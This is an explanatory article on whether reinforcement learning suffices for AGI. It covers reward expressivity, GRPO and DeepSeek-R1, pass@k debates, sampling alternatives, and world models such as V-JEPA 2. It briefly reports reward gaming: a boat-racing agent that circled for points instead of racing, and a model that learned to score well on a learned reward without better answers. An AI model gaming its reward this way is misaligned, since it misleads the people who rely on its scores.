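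The ceiling argument also concerns a higher level of ability than AGI requires. Silver and Sutton conclude that imitation alone probably can't produce *superhuman* intelligence in many important areas. A system could do all the intellectual work that people do without exceeding the best of them, and the argument doesn't rule out reaching that level by imitation. The argument is relevant to AGI mainly because people's work includes discovery, and a system that could only repeat what scientists had already found wouldn't be doing a scientist's job.

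### The company testing the idea

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to build a "superlearner" without human data. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel because it gave AI a wonderful shortcut but will run out. He says a system that teaches itself is more like renewable energy. SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI 'superlearner'* (2026) reported in April that the company would skip pretraining and put its models in simulations, where they could learn from one another.

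Ineffable Intelligence's investors include Sequoia Capital, Nvidia, Google and a British government fund, Sovereign AI. The fund says it also gives the start-ups it backs access to the UK's largest AI supercomputers (Sovereign AI, 2026). In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google would supply computing power, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. The new leadership, which Kahn (2026) named in September in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, includes Junhyuk Oh, who will run the company's RL work. Oh's program discovered a learning rule that beat the human-designed ones on Atari games.

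So far the announcements have been about money, computers and staff. Transformer says that Ineffable has no product and probably won't have one for quite some time, and neither Kahn nor Stanciuc mentions a technical result. The funding shows that experienced investors think the idea is worth an expensive test, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, but his reasoning is a problem for Ineffable's plan. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he believes the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world. He also calls training on synthetic data a big mistake. If he is right, a superlearner trained in simulation would have to relearn much of what it knows outside it. Silver could reply that general skill at learning might carry over even when the particular lessons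 don't, but nobody has shown this on a large scale.

### Can one number express every goal?

Some criticism of the reward hypothesis comes from RL's own supporters. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the present step (the state, the action and perhaps the state that follows). Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both this paper and "Reward is enough".

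In a version of one of their examples, a night guard passes the front door and then the back door, and can check or skip each. The owner is equally happy if the guard checks both doors or only one, but objects if the guard skips both. Suppose the reward for each door depends only on what the guard does there. If checking both doors earns the same as skipping only the back door, then checking and skipping the back door must earn the same. The same reasoning applies to the front door. Skipping both doors therefore earns as much as checking both, even though the owner objects to it.

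There are two ways round this. The owner could settle for a reward that ranks every acceptable routine above the bad one without ranking the acceptable ones equally, for example by giving 1 point for each door checked. The guard would then always check both doors, which the owner doesn't mind. Or the state could record whether the guard checked the front door, so that skipping the back door loses 1 point only if the guard also skipped the front one. Abel and colleagues warn that remembering the past gets computationally demanding. A reward that depended on 30 earlier yes-or-no choices might have to distinguish about a billion histories.

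They also give algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which rewards of this kind can express tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

A more philosophical restriction is that rewards are numbers, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Someone might think that a life with more freedom is neither better nor worse than a life with more security, and that the two are not equally good either. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no reward can represent such a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for Sutton's claim to hold, without confirming or refuting the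 claim itself.

These results limit the reward hypothesis, but they weaken "Reward is enough" much less. Silver and colleagues need only one reward that would make an agent intelligent while pursuing it, not a reward for every conceivable goal, and none of the proofs rules out such a reward.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute the 2021 hypothesis, arguing that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives and that a single reward number does this badly. A delivery robot, for example, might have to balance speed against safety.

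| Plan | Speed | Safety | Score with weight w on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |

Whatever the value of w, either the reckless or the timid plan scores at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced plan, even if the owner would prefer it. Weighted sums have this limit, but other ways of computing a single number can avoid it. Multiplying speed by safety, for example, selects the balanced plan, which scores 16 while the other two score 0.

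Vamplew and colleagues also cite rules such as "safety first, with speed only to break ties", which no single number can represent when the scores are on a continuous scale. If the scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the number 11 × safety + speed represents the rule, because one extra point of safety always outweighs the largest difference in speed.

Their argument about changing goals is harder to answer. A robot that has recorded speed and safety separately can adjust at once if its owner starts to care more about safety, but one that received only a combined score can't tell how much of it came from each. Animals seem to keep such signals separate, since pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution has a single objective, reproduction, but say it produced organisms with many objectives.

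Silver and Sutton later conceded that one fixed reward doesn't look suitable for a general-purpose assistant. They suggest a second network that takes the user's request as input and combines signals from the world into a reward that fits it. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's later comments would correct how these are combined. The agent still maximizes one number at a time, but the separate signals remain available, which is much of what Vamplew and colleagues had asked for. An agent with several rewards still learns by RL, so the dispute is not about whether to use RL.

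### Enough in principle, too slow in practice

The more serious problem is speed. Suppose the two-button machine gave a reward only after 20 correct presses in a row. An agent pressing at random would succeed about once in a million attempts, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Until then every reward would be zero, so the policy gradient would not change the policy. Somebody who had watched one successful attempt could copy it immediately.

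Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They reply that an agent can learn from more than the reward itself, by estimating values, building a model that predicts its observations, or watching other agents. All of these help, but value estimates are of little use before the agent has found any reward. RL researchers have therefore tried rewarding curiosity, for example with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This works better when those states lead to something useful.

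Board games avoid the problem because a system can learn by playing an opponent of equal strength. When AlphaZero began training, it and its opponent were equally weak, and one of them usually won, so reward was available from the start. The opponent then improved at the same pace as AlphaZero. Most work, such as running a hospital, provides no such opponent to learn against.

Games are also quick to play. If each attempt at a task took a day, 44 million attempts would take about 120,000 years, or 12 years with 10,000 copies working at once. A better algorithm might need far fewer attempts, as people do. Transformer notes that a Florida teenager needs 50 hours of supervised practice to get a driving licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. The teenager has also spent about 16 years learning how objects and people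 move, but even that is far less experience than Waymo's system has had, so much faster learning must be possible.

Silver and Sutton admit that the game-playing systems never moved beyond simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. They expect that agents with access to the real world will find plenty of numbers to learn from, such as profits, error rates, crop yields and exam results. But a number can rise without any improvement in what people care about. Early OpenAI researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, and the agent drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Silver and Sutton propose letting users correct the reward as problems appear, though they don't claim that this guarantees good behaviour.

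Like some of Byrnes's critics, they note that gaining experience of the physical world takes time. A new drug, for example, still needs lengthy trials, and such delays could slow AI's self-improvement.

### Enough doesn't mean only

Even if every objection so far failed and RL was certain to produce AGI given enough time, it wouldn't follow that RL is the only route, because other methods might also produce AGI. To show that RL is the only route, its supporters would have to show that every alternative either fails or turns out to depend on RL.

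"Reward is enough" mostly claims that reward is sufficient for intelligence, but in one passage Silver and colleagues write that RL agents "may be the only feasible solutions" in environments as complex as the natural world. They reason that nobody can program in advance a response to everything a long-lived agent might meet, so the agent must keep adapting. This is a good argument for continual learning, but not yet for learning from reward, because an agent could also keep adapting by improving its predictions and using them to plan.

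They also argue that the alternatives fall short because prediction provides no principle for choosing actions, copying people can't optimise for goals that people don't have, and a fixed collection of data rarely contains the solution to a new problem. These objections are reasonable against each method used alone, but they don't rule out combinations. A predictor combined with a goal and a planner does have a principle for choosing actions. The robot that practised with cups in the first section is a simple example.

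Evolution is an awkward example for the stronger claim that AGI requires learning from reward. It produced human intelligence by mutation and selection, without an agent that learned from reward during its lifetime. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward, which brings evolution inside their framework. But if evolution counts as learning from reward, so does any process that favours what works, and the claim rules out very little.

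Silver and Sutton's definition is just as broad. It covers any system that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, "by any means", including one whose parameters never change and which adapts only to feedback in its context. A language model that tries a command, reads the error message and tries another is therefore already doing RL, but only in this broad sense.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* is open to a similar misreading. It says that a system able to achieve everything we mean by goals and purposes would have to maximize expected reward, at least implicitly. If Sutton's hypothesis is right, that describes how the finished system behaves but doesn't tell us whether its developers used RL, imitation or some method nobody has invented yet.

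*AGI and the RL lottery* remains the clearest case for RL alone in the narrow sense. Silver is less dismissive of other approaches than his company's plans might suggest. When he launched Ineffable, he wrote that "Other forms of AI will succeed in my absence", naming language, video and code. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can go a long way.

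Confidence in RL doesn't rule out an unknown recipe either. Silver and colleagues allow that a good reward-maximizing agent might depend on algorithms nobody has discovered. By 2025, Silver and Sutton thought existing technology was a strong enough foundation, given the right algorithms. That view doesn't settle how many of those algorithms have been found. Kahn sees Oh's appointment as a sign that Ineffable will use AI to search for new algorithms.

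## What has reinforcement learning added to language models?

While Ineffable Intelligence prepares its test, the best evidence about large-scale RL comes from language models, whose developers apply RLVR after pretraining.

### How RLVR works

The best-known algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek developed. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the company used it. Each training step has four parts:

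1. The model writes several answers to the same question, including its reasoning. DeepSeek's model wrote 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison gives each answer an advantage, A:

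A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation (std) are calculated from the group's rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question.

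An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. Using the group's average reward instead saves a lot of memory and computation.

GRPO also limits how far one step can change the model. For each answer, training maximizes

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · D

The ratio ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. "Clip" keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, training gives no further credit for making a correct answer more likely once it is 20% more likely than before. D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

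Every part of the answer receives the same advantage, so training on a correct solution also reinforces any pointless detour in it, just as winning a game reinforced the blunders made along the way.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek tried the simplest form of this method on a model named R1-Zero. Developers usually train a pretrained model to copy worked examples before they start RL, but DeepSeek skipped that stage. It rewarded the model only for correct results and for keeping its reasoning separate from its final answer.

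The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its answers also grew much longer, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often as it went back over its own steps.

R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes about 5.3 million attempts, roughly an eighth of the number of games AlphaZero needed for chess. R1-Zero needed fewer because it could already solve some of the problems at the start.

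Only the RL stage did without worked examples. The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), including a lot of mathematics and code. Some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute can bring it out.

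R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek alternated between imitation and RL. The table shows the percentage scores after each stage. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and in AlpacaEval a language model judges answers to everyday requests.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
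|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RL only) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| R1, after copying a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| After copying a larger, more varied set | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| After RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

The extra stages raised R1's mathematics score only two points above R1-Zero's, and R1 did slightly worse on science questions. They mainly improved how well it handled ordinary requests. DeepSeek published both the method and the models, and in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher called R1 "quite influential" on other RL research that year.

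### Does RL create ability or select it?

R1-Zero may have learned new ways to reason, or it may have become more likely to use ones its base model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

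In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each on 2% of its attempts. RL raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second.

| | First problem | Second problem | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% | 99% |
| After RL | 0.9 | 0 | 45% | 50% |

The RL-trained model does far better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at about 35 attempts and almost always solves both problems when given 256.

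Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The RL-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models solved more when both had many attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as RL went on, while pass@256 fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their RL-trained versions could.

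Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had answered seven of the hardest AIME problems, and the researchers found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. Programming is a better check, because a program that passes a full set of tests is almost never a lucky guess. The pattern was the same in programming.

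They also tested distillation, in which a small model copies the written reasoning of a stronger one. Unlike RL, distillation raised pass@k at every k they tried. The small model can learn approaches from the stronger one that it would hardly ever have produced on its own.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that no RL algorithm of this kind makes progress if the base model can't produce any correct answers. Strictly speaking, that condition never holds, because language models give every possible text some probability, however tiny. Yue and colleagues similarly concede that even random typing would find a correct solution in an astronomical number of attempts. The useful dispute is about whether RL lets models solve problems that were out of reach in practice.

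### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would give a model abilities that its base model lacks. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for longer and reported that it found reasoning strategies its base model didn't find even in a great many attempts.

Longer training has its own problems. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run in which programming scores suddenly collapsed as training continued. The researchers recovered by resetting the optimiser's record of recent updates and the reference copy of the model, which the model is penalised for drifting from. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, gains from even the improved method shrank after thousands of steps, and the model then stopped improving or got worse.

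*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) instead attributes the falling pass@256 scores to too much practice on problems the model can already solve. When the researchers trained the model only on the hardest group of problems, which it had failed in all eight trial attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. After RL, the model could also solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row.

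The second result is weaker than it looks. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of these problems were probably solvable with more attempts. The first result is more convincing because it compares the two models on the whole test. It also suggests that the choice of practice problems caused part of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw.

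RL might also build a new ability from old ones. Suppose a solution has five steps, and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It completes all five about once in 3,000 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model completes the solution 59% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes the complete solution is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates abilities in this way. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) agrees that models may learn to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is still unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

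Researchers have also studied the networks' internals, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models represent errors in arithmetic, and concludes that RLVR changes what the models write but leaves those representations largely unchanged. The studies measured different things, so both may be right.

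In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the most informative recent comparison, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two base models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Most often, training raised the score on the first attempt and lowered the score with 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base models rarely solved, one model's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one programming test.

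Cheng and colleagues also sorted the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. With the same number of answers sampled from each model, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet about 13% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the RL-trained model's answers used a much faster search.

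Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model lacks a strategy, since one it uses 4% of the time would be missing from about half of such samples. Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which RL only changes how often a language model picks each strategy it already has. This change can widen or narrow the range of problems the language model solves in a given number of attempts. Raising a strategy's use from one answer in 10,000 to one in 10 makes a big difference even if RL didn't create the strategy.

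In February 2026 the survey on reward modelling called the dispute unresolved. The later results suggest that neither side is probably right in every case. In most tests, RL makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. It can also make harder problems practical to solve, especially when developers choose the training problems for that purpose.

### How much can better sampling do?

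If RL mostly selects among a base model's existing answers, a better way of choosing among them might work without RL. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling. They aimed to pick each complete answer with probability proportional to p^α, where p is its probability under the base model. They set α to 4, which favours answers that were already likely.

Developers often use a simpler method, lowering the model's "temperature" so that it picks likely words more often. This sharpens one word choice at a time, which can give quite different results. Suppose a model can write three solutions to a problem. The correct one has a probability of 40%. The other two have a probability of 30% each and start with the same mistake, so the model makes that mistake 60% of the time. Raising the probabilities of the two possible openings to the fourth power increases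 the chance of the mistake to 84%. If we instead raise the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power, the model picks the correct one 61% of the time.

A computer can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes a block of text, then picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. The algorithm compares how probable the old and new versions are and uses a weighted coin toss to decide whether to keep the new one. After ten rewrites, the model goes on to the next block. The method doesn't train the model or check whether its answers are correct.

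These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, in per cent.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

In mathematics, lowering the temperature alone gave two thirds of RL's gain, and power sampling gave 87%. In programming, which the RL training hadn't covered, power sampling did better than RL. It also kept the variety that RL loses, so its pass@k stayed above the RL-trained model's. Its main drawback is that it generates almost nine times as many tokens per answer. Later work, including *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), tries to make the rewrites more efficient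 by placing them where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain.

On harder problems, the method has done much worse. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on AIME problems with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems and 13.8% of the 2025 problems, compared with about 23% in both years with RL. It was also more likely than with ordinary sampling to repeat itself or reach the length limit before giving an answer. Choosing the most probable answer works well when the model usually reasons correctly, but on these problems it usually didn't.

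To find the source of RL's advantage, Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the answers while running the RL-trained model alongside it. Wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed, the researchers used the RL-trained model's token. These substitutions, made at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10% to 18.4%. The RL-trained model alone had reached 19.3%, so the substitutions recovered about 90% of the gain.

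The first of these tokens was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. A relaxed opening apparently leads the model into longer and more careful reasoning. The rest of the gain came mostly from later choices, and inserting words such as "wait" by fixed rules couldn't replace them.

With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model alone. The combined system is impractical to run because both networks have to process every token, but the result suggests that RL in this case mainly changed a small number of the model's decisions. Those decisions can still matter a great deal, since everything the model writes afterwards depends on them.

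### The cost of learning from pass or fail

A reward of 1 or 0 contains very little information. If an answer is correct with probability p, the most that one result can tell the model, in bits, is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

When a model succeeds on 50% of its attempts, finding out whether an attempt succeeded provides 1 bit of information. At a 1% success rate, it provides only about 0.08 bits on average, because the model nearly always fails and another failure adds little information. If each attempt at that rate is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes about 124,000 tokens for every bit of feedback. In pretraining, the text provides the correct next token at every position.

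Sampling answers in groups doesn't solve this problem. With a 1% success rate, 85% of groups of 16 answers contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems of the right difficulty, and have to replace them with harder ones as the model improves. Pretraining provides far more information than reward does, though comparing the quantities is a little unfair, since much of what a model learns from text concerns spelling and trivia, while every bit of reward is about whether an attempt succeeded.

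The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this means scaling RL takes a lot of compute. In 2025 he estimated from OpenAI's published charts that RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute as longer thinking does to raise a score by the same amount. For example, an improvement that requires letting the model think for 100 times as long would require about 10,000 times as much RL. By his calculation, scaling up RL again by the same factor as companies already had would take about five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year.

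*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measured the returns directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Its authors describe progress with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of answers that are correct after an amount of compute C, and R_0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the method approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it is halfway there, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, the halfway point is 1,000 hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 1,000 hours, 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000. The first tenfold increase in compute after the halfway point adds about 16 points, and the next adds about three.

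When the researchers fitted this curve to the early part of a run, it closely predicted the result after 100,000 hours. Different training methods had different ceilings, so a company that nears the ceiling of one method can look for another with a higher ceiling. Cheng and colleagues found that similar curves were less dependable and that their accuracy varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

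AI companies have been more optimistic. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it wrote that large-scale RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. That doesn't contradict Ord, who agreed that more RL helps and was estimating how much compute each improvement takes. The slowdown his estimate suggests had not appeared in Epoch's index by September 2026. Better methods and cheaper computation may have offset it, or RL may not have reached the point where further gains take much more compute.

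### Tasks that a program can't grade

Mathematics and programming suit RLVR because answers are easy to check. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts these tasks with matching readers' preferences, which are subjective and give a much less reliable reward. If RL helped only with checkable problems, it would be useful for only a limited part of the work people do.

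Some gains from RL on mathematics carry over to other subjects, but success in mathematics was a poor predictor of how performance elsewhere would change. Karan and Du's mathematics model improved at programming and science after RL on mathematics alone, but the programming score of another model in the same study, Phi-3.5-mini, fell from 21.3% to 13.4%. Cheng and colleagues gave two models the same mathematical training and found that their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions.

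The alternative is to train a second network to predict which answers people would prefer, and to use its score as the reward. DeepSeek did this in the last stage of R1's training, and R1's AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1 to 87.6. The reward network had learned from comparisons made by one of DeepSeek's language models, and AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge, so some of this rise may reflect a bias that language models share. DeepSeek used this kind of reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because over more steps the model tended to learn ways to score well without giving better answers.

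Slow checks are also a problem. Testing a change to a large piece of software takes much longer than checking a number, and Guo and colleagues say this is why they did little RL on software engineering. They reported no huge improvement there over the company's earlier model. Companies have since put more effort into such tasks, and Transformer credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in coding, computer use and reasoning. It also reports that models still struggle in open-ended situations, where it's hard to say which action deserves a reward.

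### How much of the recipe is RL?

RL's share of training has grown quickly. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 processor hours for all of R1's extra training, around 5% of the 2.8 million it had used for the base model. In December 2025, the company said that the stages after pretraining for DeepSeek-V3.2 had cost more than 10% as much as pretraining itself. Elon Musk's company xAI had already said in July 2025 that it trained Grok 4 with RL "at pretraining scale". Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows the share for their 2026 models.

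Even when reinforcement learning uses a large share of the compute, most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining, as Transformer reports. This is plausible because each reward carries little information. A model could hardly learn chemistry or French from a series of passes and fails, but it can learn to check its work.

This makes RL an important ingredient of the best current recipe and weakens the case for relying on prediction alone, but it doesn't show that RL could be the whole recipe. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before receiving any reward. An untrained network would produce random characters and never earn a reward for a correct answer. The success of reasoning models is therefore weak evidence about whether Silver's superlearner can do without human data.

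Distillation makes it harder to judge how much RL has contributed, because a small model can learn to reason by imitating another model, without any reward. But the teacher in Yue and colleagues' experiment was DeepSeek-R1, which had developed much of its reasoning through RL. Once one model has an ability, others can easily learn it by imitation, but so far RL has been one of the main ways to produce that first model.

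## Which other routes are serious candidates, and do they avoid reinforcement learning?

Researchers are pursuing at least seven routes to AGI besides the pure form of RL that Ineffable Intelligence is betting on. A route counts against the claim that RL is the only route if it works without learning from reward and has a realistic chance of producing general ability.

### Further scaling of prediction

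The most conventional route is to keep scaling up pretraining. A network that predicts text can gain general skill because documents vary so much. Suppose a document lists three words of an invented language with their plurals, then gives a fourth word. The network can't have memorised the fourth plural, so to predict it, the network has to infer the rule from the first three. Training on billions of documents therefore favours networks that can learn from earlier text in the same document. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a large network can acquire this ability from prediction alone.

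Predictors can also form an internal picture of what a text describes. Transformer recounts a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it the board or the rules, yet its internal activity represented the board, and it used this representation to play. In another experiment, transformer models learned to predict New York driving directions almost perfectly, but their internal maps were full of impossible streets. When the researchers marked 1% of the real streets as closed, the models' accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

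The main objection is that a system trained to imitate people can't do much better than people. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has holes.

One reply is that imitating many people is different from imitating one. Suppose 40% of amateur chess players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that copies them finds the best move 40% of the time. But the best move is four times as common as any single mistake, so a model that always plays the most likely move finds it every time. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. This works only when people make different mistakes, because the model will also make any mistake that most of them make.

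thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a prize nobody could claim. Anthropic has since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If the result stands, it is hard to argue that systems like Claude can't exceed existing human knowledge. But a person took part, and developers train such systems with RL as well as prediction, so the proof doesn't show that prediction alone is enough.

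Pretraining needs no RL in either sense, because a model that only predicts text takes no actions. It is also still improving. According to thezvi, OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time and has proposed using it to track the pace of AI. A perplexity of 8 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. But the leading companies all add RL to pretraining, and it's unclear how far their models would get without it.

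### World models with planning

Yann LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A video generator has to predict pixels, including details nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA predicts a compressed description of the scene, which can omit such details. An early version for still images learned with much less computation than methods that reconstruct pixels, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

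Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system on more than a million hours of internet video. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers called a representation. Training hides parts of each clip, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the representation of the hidden parts. The objective is to minimize

‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, m marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over the hidden parts only. The encoder could satisfy this objective uselessly by giving every clip the same representation, so that the predictor is always right. To prevent this, training takes the target from Ē, a slowly changing average of the encoder's recent versions, and never adjusts the target to make it easier to predict.

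The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor using less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people had steered by remote control. The predictor learned how the representation changes after each movement. The recordings included failed attempts, and the researchers didn't tell the system which attempts had succeeded or what the task was.

A person gives the robot a picture of the goal, and the program searches for the movement whose predicted result is closest to that picture. Suppose the gripper has to move 9 centimetres to the right. The program tries movements of −6, 1, 7 and 12 centimetres inside the model, and the predicted results miss the goal by 15, 8, 2 and 3 centimetres. It keeps the two best, 7 and 12, and tries new movements around their average of 9.5. The real system compared 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds on one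 gaming GPU. The robot makes the chosen movement, looks again, and repeats the search.

Assran and colleagues tested the robot in two laboratories that did not appear in the training recordings. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded movements and had trained on many more of them. The table gives average success rates from ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo (imitation) | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
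|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Planning clearly beat imitation here, although ten attempts is a small sample. But for the last two tasks, the researchers also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, with the object in the gripper and then near its destination. They had thus broken the goal into smaller goals themselves, which is the part of planning that matters most for AGI. Longer plans are harder because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows rapidly. With ten possible movements at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

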